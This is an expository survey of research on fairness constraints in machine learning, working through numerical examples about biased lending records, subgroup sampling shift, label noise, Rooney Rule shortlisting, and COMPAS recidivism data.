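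Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either extreme holds in practice, so they add a parameter for the fraction of the recorded gap between the groups that is real. In the example of 600 records, the recorded base rates are 50% in group A and 17% in group B. If repayers went missing at random, the constraint reduces errors as long as less than 90% of that gap is real. Yeom and Tschantz would set the fraction through "social research and public dialogue". They prefer to use fairness tests for diagnosis and deliberately offer no algorithm for passing theirs, because forcing a model to pass would treat the symptom rather than the cause.

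### An ideal distribution always exists

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that when a fair classifier is less accurate on the given data, one can always construct an "ideal" distribution on which the same classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible. This seems to offer a way around the problem.

They explain the trade-off by separability, which is how well the available features distinguish a group's positives from its negatives. They measure it with Chernoff information, which describes the lowest achievable error rate. In their setting, where half of each group is positive, equally separable groups produce no trade-off, at least in the approximation they use for error rates. If one group is less separable, its best classifier misses more of its positives, and equalising these miss rates makes decisions worse for at least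 one group.

The example uses exam scores that follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The percentages below follow from these distributions.

| | Pass mark | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
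| Advantaged group, best mark | 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged group, best mark | 2.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged group, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

The ideal distribution lowers the average score of the disadvantaged group's unqualified people from 1 to 0. A pass mark of 2 is then best for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3%.

The proof shows that such a distribution exists, but not that it is the true one, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not unique. They also assume from the start that fairness and accuracy do not conflict in the construct space. Interpreting the ideal distribution as that space requires the further assumption that both groups are as separable there as the more separable group is in the data. A sceptic who thinks the groups differ has no reason to accept either assumption.

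Blum and Stangl measure accuracy on the bank's future applicants. In the exam example, the constraint makes decisions fairer but doesn't make them more accurate for future candidates. The labels there are already correct, and the problem is the exam. Unless somebody changes the exam, future candidates will have scores like the present ones, and a pass mark of 2 will misjudge 9.1% of the disadvantaged group, compared with 6.7% for a pass mark of 2.5.

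Better information about the disadvantaged group can reduce error both with and without a fairness constraint. Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra feature improves separability exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which its unqualified people average 1 and its qualified people average 2. Adding this test reduces the lowest achievable error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%, or from 9.1% to 7.3% when equal opportunity is required.

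### Choosing from a ranked pool

The role of equal ability is easiest to see when a committee picks the top few people from a list. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a hiring committee that chooses finalists from two groups. Every applicant has a hidden potential, such as the number of citations a scholar will eventually receive. The committee judges majority applicants' potential correctly but divides minority applicants' potential by some factor. Blum and Stangl cite this paper as their direct motivation.

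Kleinberg and Raghavan study a remedy called the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 for head coaching jobs. It requires a team to interview at least one minority candidate. Supporters think it offsets bias, while critics worry that it makes committees interview weaker candidates.

Suppose a committee must choose four finalists from eight applicants. It scores the four from group A at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the four from group B at 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Without a fairness constraint, it picks three from group A and one from group B. If a rule requires two from group B, it replaces the applicant scored 6 with the one scored 3.5.

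| | True potential in group B | Total potential without the rule | Total potential with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee halves group B's potential | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 33 | 34 |
| The committee judges everyone correctly | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 28.5 | 26 |

The rule produces the best possible selection if the committee is biased and makes the selection worse if it is not, even though the committee's scores are identical in both cases.

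Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extend the model to full rankings. They prove that some set of minimums, one for each group and each length of shortlist, restores the best ranking no matter how strong the bias is. This works because the bias lowers the scores of everyone in a group by the same factor. The committee still ranks the members of each group correctly and errs only in merging the two lists, so it only needs to be told how many people to take from each. But the right minimums are each group's counts in the true best ranking, which nobody can see. In the example, the right minimum for group B is two in one case and one in the other.

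Equal ability supplies the missing number. If every applicant's potential comes from the same distribution, Celis and colleagues show that the expected number from group B among the best $k$ is

$$k \times \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the sizes of the groups. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. In the example, this gives two out of four. The actual number also tends to be close to the expected one in long lists. Among the best 100 people from two large groups of equal size, their bound puts the chance that group B supplies 30 or fewer at less than one in 2,000. In tests on scores from an Indian engineering entrance exam and on a corpus of research papers, Celis and colleagues found that simple proportional rules came close to the best possible ranking.

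Even when the groups have equal ability, though, the Rooney Rule does not always help, because when a slightly biased committee picks no minority finalists, the people it picks usually are the strongest applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an exact condition for when the rule helps in large pools where potential follows a power law, meaning that a few people have far more of it than the rest. With two finalists, groups of equal size, and a $1/t^2$ chance that an applicant's potential exceeds $t$, the rule raises the finalists' expected total potential only if the committee divides minority applicants' potential by more than about 1.85. If the committee is so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant, the rule helps as long as there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants.

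They also show how to estimate the committee's bias from past hires. Suppose the two pools are the same size every year, and 4 of 20 hires came from the minority. If both groups have the same distribution of potential, the most likely bias factor is 2. But a fair committee would be just as likely to make those hires if minority applicants had half the potential. The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the groups are alike, as does the bank's estimate of its missing repayers in the earlier discussion of reweighting.

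### Evidence that the groups are alike

Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Yeom and Tschantz use a similar case, in which a sentencing judge wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend but has data only on whether past defendants were caught. There is evidence that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime.

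In such cases, "we're all equal" is a finding about a particular behaviour, supported by evidence from outside the arrest records. It doesn't show that the groups are equal in other behaviours. Two groups may use a drug equally often but repay loans at different rates, perhaps because past discrimination has left one of them with lower incomes. So anyone who relies on equal base rates has to show that they hold in the setting being studied. Arrest data also fit the theorem's other conditions poorly, because the theorem requires accurate records for one group and police miss offenders in every group.

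Kleinberg and Raghavan make a more modest case for assuming identical distributions. They say that in many settings the differences between groups appear small compared with the effects of bias, and that identical groups are the natural case to understand first. A bank needs the first claim to be true. The constraint still removed most of the excess errors when $h^*$ approved 50% of one group and 40% of the other, so the groups only have to be similar enough that the bias matters more than the difference between them.

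A bank can also gather evidence by lending. Under the constraint, it lends to a part of group B in which its old records list 80 repayers and 100 defaulters. About 80% of these new borrowers will repay if most repayers were missing from those records, and about 44% will if the records were accurate. If the bank records every outcome, then after 20 loans it would expect about 16 repayments in the first case and 9 in the second. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies a similar possibility in hiring, where a panel that must shortlist minority candidates every year sees how good they are and may revise its opinion.

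## Does a constraint help when groups are sampled in the wrong proportions?

In the examples so far, the records misrepresented the people in group B. Under subpopulation shift, the data within each group are sound and only the group proportions are wrong. Maity and colleagues give the example of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. These programs make more mistakes on dark-skinned people, partly because light-skinned people are overrepresented in the training images.

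Wrong proportions do no harm when data is unlimited and each group has its own rule, as in Blum and Stangl's model, because the best rule for group B is the same whether the group supplies 10% or 50% of the records. They do harm when both groups must share one rule, such as a single scorecard, because training then favours the group with more records. They also do harm when group B has too few records to learn from.

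### Risk profiles

Maity and colleagues summarise a classifier by its risk profile, the list of its error rates in each group. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the two rates. Because the data within each group are sound, a classifier has the same profile in the records as in the true population, and only the weights differ. If group B's share is $r$ in the true population and $\tilde r$ in the records, the bank wants to minimise the first of these sums, but ordinary training minimises the second:

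$$(1-r)R_A + rR_B \qquad\qquad (1-\tilde r)R_A+\tilde r R_B$$

Each available classifier is a point on a graph with group A's error rate on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. If the bank may also choose between classifiers at random, the points fill a convex region, meaning one without dents. Classifiers with the same total error lie on a straight line. Ordinary training finds the line with the lowest total error that still touches the region, and the trained classifier is the point where they touch.

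The slope of the line depends on the group proportions. If group A makes up 90% of the records, one percentage point of error in group A counts as much as nine in group B. Wrong proportions change the slope, so the line may leave the region at the wrong point.

Maity and colleagues first study risk parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. On the graph, the points that satisfy it lie on the diagonal, and constrained training picks the one within the region that is closest to zero. Risk parity ignores what kind of errors a classifier makes. A bank could satisfy it by wrongly approving some people in group A and wrongly refusing the same proportion of group B.

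### When equal error rates cost accuracy

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the records. Ordinary training produces a classifier that misclassifies 10% of group A and 30% of group B, while training under risk parity produces one that misclassifies 18% of each group.

Theorem 3.2 of Maity and colleagues gives the point at which the constraint starts to pay. If ordinary training does worse on group B than on group A, it is at least as accurate as constrained training on the true population exactly when

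$$1-r \;\geq\; \frac{R_B-R_{\text{par}}}{R_B-R_A}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the error rates from ordinary training and $R_{\text{par}}$ is the common error rate under risk parity. Here the right side is $(30-18)/(30-10)$, or 0.6. The constraint therefore lowers overall accuracy whenever group A makes up more than 60% of the true population.

The table adds a third classifier that the bank could have chosen, with error rates of 14% in group A and 20% in group B. The last column shows the best the bank could do with these three classifiers if it weighted the groups by their true shares.

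| Group A's true share | Error of ordinary training | Error under risk parity | Error with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 75% | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| 60% | 18% | 18% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% | 17% |

A mild shortage of group B's records is therefore no reason to impose the constraint if the bank cares only about accuracy. Ordinary training makes the fewest errors when the population has the same proportions as the records, and in this case the constraint lowers accuracy there by six percentage points. Each percentage point by which group B's true share exceeds its share of the records narrows that gap by only 0.2 points. Group B would have to make up 40% of the population, four times its share of the records, before the two methods were equally accurate.

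Maity and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in a simulation. They trained on data in which the minority made up a fifth of the examples, then varied the minority's share of the test population. Enforcing fairness reduced accuracy when that share was below a certain level. But they enforced demographic parity, so the simulation illustrates the theorem without testing it directly.

If the bank knows the true shares, it can reweight the groups. With unlimited data, no constraint can beat training on the correct weights, because that training already minimises the error the bank cares about. Risk parity is more useful when the bank doesn't know the true shares. Every classifier on the diagonal has the same total error whatever the group proportions, so the bank can expect an 18% error rate in any population. For the same reason, constrained training returns the same classifier from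 any mix of the two groups. If the best classifier for the true population has equal error rates, constrained training recovers it no matter how badly the records misstate the proportions.

### Which shifts the constraint can undo

The paper's more general constraint compares groups' error rates among people who share some further attribute. If that attribute is the true label, the groups must have equal error rates among positives and equal error rates among negatives. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the same as equalised odds.

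The risk profile now has four entries instead of two, one for the repayers and one for the defaulters in each group. Subpopulation shift means the records contain these four kinds of people in the wrong proportions, but each kind is represented by typical members. This includes missing positives, since losing repayers at random changes only their number.

Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds. It refuses the same share $m$ of repayers in both groups and approves the same share $f$ of defaulters in both. Its error on the records is then

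$$\tilde P(Y=1)\,m+\tilde P(Y=0)\,f$$

where $\tilde P(Y=1)$ is the share of repayers in all the records together. The groups have dropped out of the formula. It makes no difference to constrained training which group the repayers come from, only how many there are overall.

Maity and colleagues therefore split the shift into two parts. One changes the mix of groups among repayers and among defaulters, and the constraint fully corrects for it, however large it is. The other changes the overall share of repayers, which the constraint does not correct for. Training then still finds the best classifier only if that classifier would also be best with the altered share.

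Their Theorem 4.3 states this for any constraint of this kind. It assumes that the region of profiles is convex, that the profiles are the same in the records and the true population, and that the best classifier for the true population satisfies the constraint. Constrained training then recovers the best profile $R^*$ if and only if

$$\Pi_{\mathcal F}(P^*-\tilde P)-P^*\;\in\;\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}(R^*)+\mathcal F^{\perp}$$

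Here $P^*$ lists the shares of the four kinds of people in the true population, and $\tilde P$ lists their shares in the records. $\mathcal F$ is the set of profiles that satisfy the constraint, and $\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ keeps only the part of the shift that lies along $\mathcal F$. $\mathcal F^\perp$, the recoverable part, contains everything at right angles to $\mathcal F$. The normal cone $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}(R^*)$ describes the weights under which $R^*$ would have the fewest errors anyway. In plain terms, $R^*$ must still have the fewest recorded errors among the fair classifiers.

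A sufficient condition is that the whole shift lies in $\mathcal F^\perp$. For equalised odds, this means the records have the same overall share of repayers as the true population. Undersampling group B meets this condition if both groups repay at the same rate. Suppose instead that the groups are the same size in the true population, and that 50% of group A and 30% of group B repay. The true share is then 40%, but records that are 90% from group A would put it at 48%, so the condition fails.

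### Missing positives and the failing case

This explains why equalised odds works when positives are missing, and why it sometimes fails. In the example of 4,000 applicants, the records contain 1,600 repayers and 2,000 defaulters, so repayers make up 44% instead of the true 50%. The classifier $h^*$ refuses 20% of repayers and approves 20% of defaulters. It therefore makes fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone if repayers make up more than 20% of the records, and fewer than approving everyone if they make up less than 80%. The fall from 50% to 44% does no damage because 44% is still within that range.

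For missing records, these limits are Blum and Stangl's two inequalities in another form. The limits allow Group B to lose most of its repayers because the constraint offsets the distortion within the group, leaving only the much smaller change in the total uncorrected.

In the earlier case where equal opportunity made things worse, repayers made up only 35% of the records. At that case's noise rate of 0.4, training under equalised odds selects $h^*$ only if repayers make up at least 40%. It therefore produces a classifier that refuses everyone too, even though $h^*$ is fair.

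Maity and colleagues draw a similar example as a triangle of profiles in which every point on the bottom edge is fair. The best classifiers for the true population are at the right-hand corner. On the biased records, ordinary training ends at the top corner and constrained training ends at the left-hand corner, which is further from the right-hand corner than the top is. Assuming that the best classifier is fair restricts the true population but doesn't limit how skewed the records can be. Plain risk parity can't fail this way, because the group proportions don't affect the comparison between classifiers on the diagonal.

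Wrong labels fall outside the theorem. They put repayers among the recorded defaulters, so the records no longer contain typical defaulters.

### The simulation and the real data

Maity and colleagues tested the case in which equalised odds should recover the best classifier. In their simulation, each example had two numerical features, and the true population contained equal numbers of positives and negatives from each of two groups. They varied the minority group's share of the training data from 2% to 50% but kept positives at half of the total. They ran the experiment 100 times at each setting.

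As the theory predicts, the constrained classifier had almost the same accuracy on the true population at every level of bias. It was more accurate than the unconstrained classifier until the bias disappeared. In one illustrative run, where the minority supplied a fifth of the training data, the constrained classifier was 3% more accurate than the unconstrained one on the true population and 1% less accurate on data with the same bias as the training set. When the minority supplied 2% of the training data, the unconstrained classifier misclassified all of the minority's negatives, and its accuracy fell to about 75%.

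They then used two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For COMPAS, they divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they were white. They trained on the original data, then tested both on similar data and on a subsample with equal numbers from each group and the original share of positives. They did the same for Adult. The table shows average accuracy over 100 random splits.

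| | Balanced test data | Test data like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| COMPAS, no effective constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| Adult, equalised odds | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Adult, no effective constraint | 84.8% | 84.7% |

The constraint helped on the balanced data and hurt on the original data in both cases. But the gain on Adult was smaller than the standard deviation across splits, about half a percentage point. Maity and colleagues also constructed the balanced population to have the properties their theorem requires. They didn't compare the constraint with reweighting, which would have been easy because they knew the target proportions.

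### Comparing the constraint with reweighting

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that it is essential to correct the group proportions before measuring a constraint's effect. If the proportions are wrong, ordinary training minimises a total loss that gives the groups the wrong weights, and a constraint may appear to help only because it happens to push the classifier in the right direction.

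Correcting them fully isn't always best with limited data. If 50 of 1,000 records come from women and the true population is half women, full correction counts each woman's record as much as 19 men's. A few unusual records can then change the classifier. Asiaee and Aryan derive a bound on the expected error and show that the weight $\lambda$ that minimises it lies between the two proportions:

$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,\tilde r$$

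The bank moves further towards the proportions in the records (a larger $\gamma$) when group B has few records or when the groups are similar. It can choose $\gamma$ by testing different values on records held back from training.

In one test on the Adult dataset, women made up 5% of the 1,000 training records but half of the target population. A classifier trained under demographic parity was 76.2% accurate, which was 1.4 points better than ordinary training (74.8%) but 1.3 points worse than a partly reweighted classifier (77.5%).

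These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With the same number of records and only 1% women, ordinary training on Adult scored 82.3%. When women made up 30% of the training data, demographic parity scored about four points lower than even ordinary training. The general argument doesn't depend on this one test, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Wrong proportions also did little harm on Adult. With 10% women in the training data, reweighting raised accuracy only from 82.8% to 83.1%, compared with a rise from 65.2% to 66.8% on COMPAS.

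Asiaee and Aryan tested demographic parity, whereas Maity and colleagues used equalised odds, so Asiaee and Aryan's results don't show that reweighting would have matched the gain on COMPAS. Reweighting also has drawbacks. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu and Hernandez (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which between 7% and 14% of people had the outcome of interest. Reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was the minority, it had about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members.

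### Does fairness carry over to a different population?

A constraint that reduces accuracy may still be worthwhile if it makes decisions fair in the true population, and it does so when only the group proportions are wrong. The three main constraints compare rates within groups, and these rates don't depend on the groups' sizes. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) state as a lemma that a fixed classifier's disparity can't change unless the data change within some group. In the first example, risk parity therefore equalises error rates even in a population where it reduces accuracy.

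Base rates may change too, for instance if a recession hits one group harder. If repayers and defaulters in each group otherwise look the same as before, their chances of approval stay the same, and so a classifier that satisfied equalised odds or equal opportunity continues to do so. Demographic parity is less stable. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write a group's approval share as

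$$\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's base rate. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, a bank approves half of a group in which half repay. If the base rate falls to 30%, it approves 38%. When this happens in only one group, a gap of 12 percentage points opens up although the classifier hasn't changed. In their simulations, the gap in approval shares grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points as base rates moved, while the gap in equalised odds stayed at about 3.

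The bank can restore demographic parity without waiting for new outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from unlabelled applicants, correct the scores and choose new cut-offs. In one test on the Adult dataset, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, though accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

Real populations usually differ in more than their base rates. In about 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018, Chen and colleagues found that features differed between states much more than the relationship between features and income did. Within a state, the main change over time was in how many people had high incomes. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which uses similar census data, reports a matching pattern for demographic parity. A classifier that satisfied it in one state could violate it in another, but one trained on national data from 2014 still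 satisfied it in 2018.

Two studies from 2026 trained classifiers on Californian census data and tested them in other states. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, used 11 states. Under standard methods for enforcing demographic parity, the overall share of people labelled positive still fell as the proportion of white residents rose. Their method, which also holds that share near a chosen level, kept it closer to that level than the standard methods did in every state. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) covers eight states and a different prediction task. Three established fairness methods were hardly fairer than an ordinary classifier in any of those states.

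Medical data can differ even more. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 American cases to recognise skin conditions from photographs. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The researchers hadn't imposed a fairness constraint, but if they had checked one on the American data, there would have been almost no gap to correct.

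Schrouff and colleagues tested what had changed and found differences in the patients' ages, in how common some conditions were at a given age and sex, and in the images of people with the same condition. The last difference breaks the assumption behind Maity and colleagues' theorem, because a classifier's error rate within a group is no longer the same in both populations. They needed labelled cases from Colombia to find this, and a bank would also need some recorded outcomes from the population it intends to serve.

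## When do constraints enforced on wrong labels do harm?

Equal opportunity copes with Blum and Stangl's labelling bias because every recorded repayer in group B really did repay. Many labels go wrong in both directions, though. A résumé screener may underrate some good candidates and overrate some poor ones, and a doctor may miss a disease in some patients and diagnose it in others who are healthy. Sharma and Deshpande's formula, with $\tilde Y$ for the recorded label, shows how such errors affect the constraint:

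$$\text{measured TPR} = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \tilde{Y}=1)\cdot \text{TPR} + \Pr(Y=0 \mid \tilde{Y}=1)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

Any useful classifier approves a smaller share of defaulters than of repayers, so if some people recorded as repayers actually defaulted, the measured approval rate for repayers is lower than the real one.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose groups A and B have 2,000 applicants each, and a quarter of each group repays. In both groups $h^*$ approves 400 of the 500 repayers and 150 of the 1,500 defaulters, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10% when measured against actual repayment. Group A's labels are correct. In group B, a random 30% of repayers and a random 30% of defaulters have the wrong label.

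| Group B | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| $h^*$ approves | 325 | 225 |
| $h^*$ refuses | 475 | 975 |

Only 350 of group B's 800 recorded repayers actually repaid. $h^*$ approves 80% of those 350 and 10% of the other 450, for a total of 325, so its measured true positive rate is about 41%. In group A the measured rate is still 80%, so equal opportunity rules out $h^*$.

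Without the constraint, training would still find $h^*$ in both groups despite these errors, at least with unlimited data, because most of the people in group B whom $h^*$ approves still appear as repayers and most of those it refuses still appear as defaulters. Demographic parity would also be harmless, because it ignores labels and $h^*$ approves the same share of each group.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank must either lower group A's rate or raise group B's. Suppose again that each group has only two kinds of applicant, those $h^*$ approves and those it refuses. Raising group B's measured rate to 80% would add 332 recorded errors, while lowering group A's to 41% would add only 123. The constrained model therefore refuses about half of the people in group A whom it should approve. Errors in group A rise from 250 to 373, and group B's decisions don't change.

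If group B is small, the harm falls on group B instead. With 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, the bank loses less accuracy by raising group B's measured rate, so it approves about 480 more people in that group, nearly 450 of whom default. Total errors rise from 500 to about 914. In this example, the harm shifts from one group to the other when group B makes up about 27% of the population.

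### When both groups share one rule

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, consider two identical groups, one with correct labels and one in which a fraction of the labels is wrong in both directions. They prove (Theorem 1) that any classifier with equal measured true positive rates for the two groups is uninformative, meaning that it approves defaulters as often as repayers.

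The proof assumes that the classifier has the same real error rates in both groups, as it would if the same rule were applied to everyone. By the formula, group A's measured rate is the TPR, while group B's is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so these measured rates can be equal only if the TPR equals the FPR. Allowing a small gap between the measured rates barely helps. With the labels in the example above and a permitted gap of 2 percentage points, the TPR could exceed the FPR by at most 3.6 points, whereas for $h^*$ the difference is 70 points.

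In a small example from the paper, an equal opportunity constraint lowers accuracy for group A and leaves it unchanged for group B. A quarter of group B's labels are wrong, and all of group A's are correct. Without the constraint, the best shared rule is right about everyone in group A and five sixths of group B. With the constraint, the best shared rule is right about only half of group A and still five sixths of group B.

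Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on the Adult census data. They flipped 30% of women's labels, in both directions, and left men's labels unchanged. They then trained one classifier without a constraint and another with an equal opportunity constraint.

| | Without constraint | Under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
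| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The figures imply that "positive" here means the majority class, which includes about 89% of women and 69% of men. A classifier that labelled everyone positive would therefore have been slightly more accurate for women than the constrained one, and only about four percentage points less accurate for men. Men lost more accuracy than women, even though the men's labels were correct.

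This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong labels, because men and women in Adult have different base rates and the constraint might have lowered accuracy even with correct labels. Another of their tests enforced equalised odds both on correct labels and with the same 30% noise on women's labels. The noise did more damage to fairness than to accuracy. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, while the largest gap between the sexes in either error rate grew from 0.5 to 7.2 percentage points.

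### Where the two noise models part

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Blum and Stangl assume that true negatives are never recorded as positives. They also let each group have its own rule. In both models, errors are random given a person's group and true label. Wang and colleagues describe Blum and Stangl's earlier positive result as applying to noise that is uniform across groups, but Blum and Stangl also corrupt only one group's labels.

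Even a few errors in the forbidden direction (defaulters recorded as repayers) matter when defaulters are common. The next table varies only the share of defaulters recorded this way, keeping the base rate at 25% and the share of mislabelled repayers at 30%.

| Defaulters recorded as repayers | Measured true positive rate of $h^*$ in group B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 59% |
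| 30% | 41% |

There are three defaulters for every repayer, so if 5% of defaulters are wrongly recorded as repayers, about 13% of the recorded repayers are really defaulters.

If the errors only go the other way, some defaulters are recorded as repayers but every recorded defaulter really defaulted. The measured false positive rate is then correct, and the bank should equalise that rate instead. Blum and Stangl's argument applies with the two labels swapped.

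By the formula, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels is sure to have equal true positive rates on the real ones only if the groups have equal base rates as well as equal noise rates. Wang and colleagues state this result in their Theorem 2 with only the condition on noise rates. Suppose both groups have 30% noise, and a classifier has a real true positive rate of 80% and a real false positive rate of 10% in each. Its measured true positive rate is 59% in a group where half repay and 41% in a group where a quarter do, so a constraint would treat it as unfair even though its real rates are equal.

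### Equal on the records, unequal in reality

In the example with 2,000 applicants per group, the bank's classifier has a measured true positive rate of 41% in both groups, but the real rates are 41% in group A and 80% in group B. If the bank audited the classifier on its own records, it would miss this 39-point gap. The constraint created the gap, since $h^*$ has the same real true positive rate in both groups.

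Missing records can produce the same false assurance even if every label is correct. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study data on people whom past decision makers filtered by their features. They use "residual unfairness" to mean the inequality that remains in the target population after a classifier passes a fairness test on the filtered data.

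Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay, 50 with strong files and 50 with average ones. A past lender gave loans to all 100 in group A, but in group B only to the 50 with strong files and 10 with average files. A classifier that approves only strong files in group B has a true positive rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%, when measured among past borrowers. To match that rate, the bank approves 83 of the 100 in group A. The real rates are then 83% and 50%, so group B, which the old lender treated more harshly, is again worse off. Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the old lender gave loans to all the average applicants in group A but to few in group B.

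When people are missing from a bank's records because of their features, the records still give the right probability of repayment for each kind of applicant, but the wrong true positive rate. Ordinary training with enough data and a flexible class of rules then already finds the best classifier, and a constraint can only move the bank away from it. Blum and Stangl study nearly the reverse case, in which people go missing at rates that depend on their true label, so the records give the right true positive rate but the wrong probability of repayment.

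Kallus and Zhou applied this to records of street stops by New York City police. They trained a classifier to decide whom to search for a weapon and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people in the records from each of five racial groups. They then estimated the same rates for the city's whole population. Among innocent people, the rate was still 11% for white people, but it was 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanics, 16% for the remaining group and 20% for white Hispanics. The estimates assume that the people stopped are typical of residents of the same race and precinct, which is hard to believe because officers chose them for looking suspicious.

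The paper's remedy is to weight each record by how under-represented people with those features are, and to measure the true positive rate on the weighted records. The bank would need the features of all applicants, but not their outcomes. It would also have to assume that, among people with the same features, the chance of being on record doesn't depend on the outcome. Kallus and Zhou note that this assumption fails if creditworthy applicants tend to find loans elsewhere.

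### How much could wrong labels hide?

Sensitivity analysis tests how bad label errors would have to be to overturn a finding, even if nobody knows how the labels went wrong. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, apply it to tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These tools learn from arrests, but some people reoffend without being arrested. "Positive" here means reoffending, the bad outcome.

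ProPublica found that one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones and missed black reoffenders less often. Some people attributed this to the higher rearrest rate among black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where white defendants reoffended just as often but the police caught fewer of them. About 12% of white defendants would then be "hidden recidivists".

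At least one of the disparities must grow once the hidden recidivists are counted. COMPAS missed 48% of the white defendants whom police rearrested, and the real figure is higher unless the tool rated at least 52% of the hidden recidivists as high risk. It also wrongly rated 23% of the other white defendants as high risk, and the real figure is lower unless it rated at most 23% of the hidden recidivists as high risk. These conditions can't both hold, so the first figure is really higher, the second is really lower, or both. The argument assumes that arrest records for black defendants are accurate or contain comparatively small errors.

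Small errors can also reverse a finding about fairness. COMPAS appeared well calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Calibration would fail if just twenty white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being rearrested. In data on 55,031 offenders from Pennsylvania, a tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would have been calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, in the pattern most favourable to calibration.

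These are worst cases, and Fogliato and colleagues say their bounds are probably too wide. They also report a result in favour of constraints. They compared four classifiers on the COMPAS data, two of them adjusted for equal opportunity, and set each to label about 30% of defendants high risk. Even if up to 20% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, no pattern of these cases would have given the unadjusted classifiers equal real error rates. For the adjusted classifiers, some patterns would have done so once the share exceeded 8%. So under these one-way errors the constraint made equal real error rates possible, though nobody knows whether the actual pattern would produce them.

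### Errors that depend on the person

The earlier recovery result requires errors to go in only one direction and to occur at random. Fogliato and colleagues drop the second condition in their main analysis because the chance of arrest probably depends on where people live and what they do.

In the lending example, group B has 500 repayers, and $h^*$ approves 400 of them. Suppose the records list 150 repayers as defaulters and contain no other errors. If chance picks the 150, the measured rate stays at 80%. If $h^*$ approves all 150, the measured rate falls to 250 out of 350, or 71%. If the 150 include all 100 repayers whom $h^*$ refuses, the measured rate rises to 100%. Every recorded repayer really repaid in all three cases, but equal opportunity works properly only in the first.

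A causal model of the errors can narrow the range if enough is known about how the errors arise. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies sensitivity analysis to such models, for both wrong labels and selective records. It does not cover errors in recorded group membership, but refers to separate results on them.

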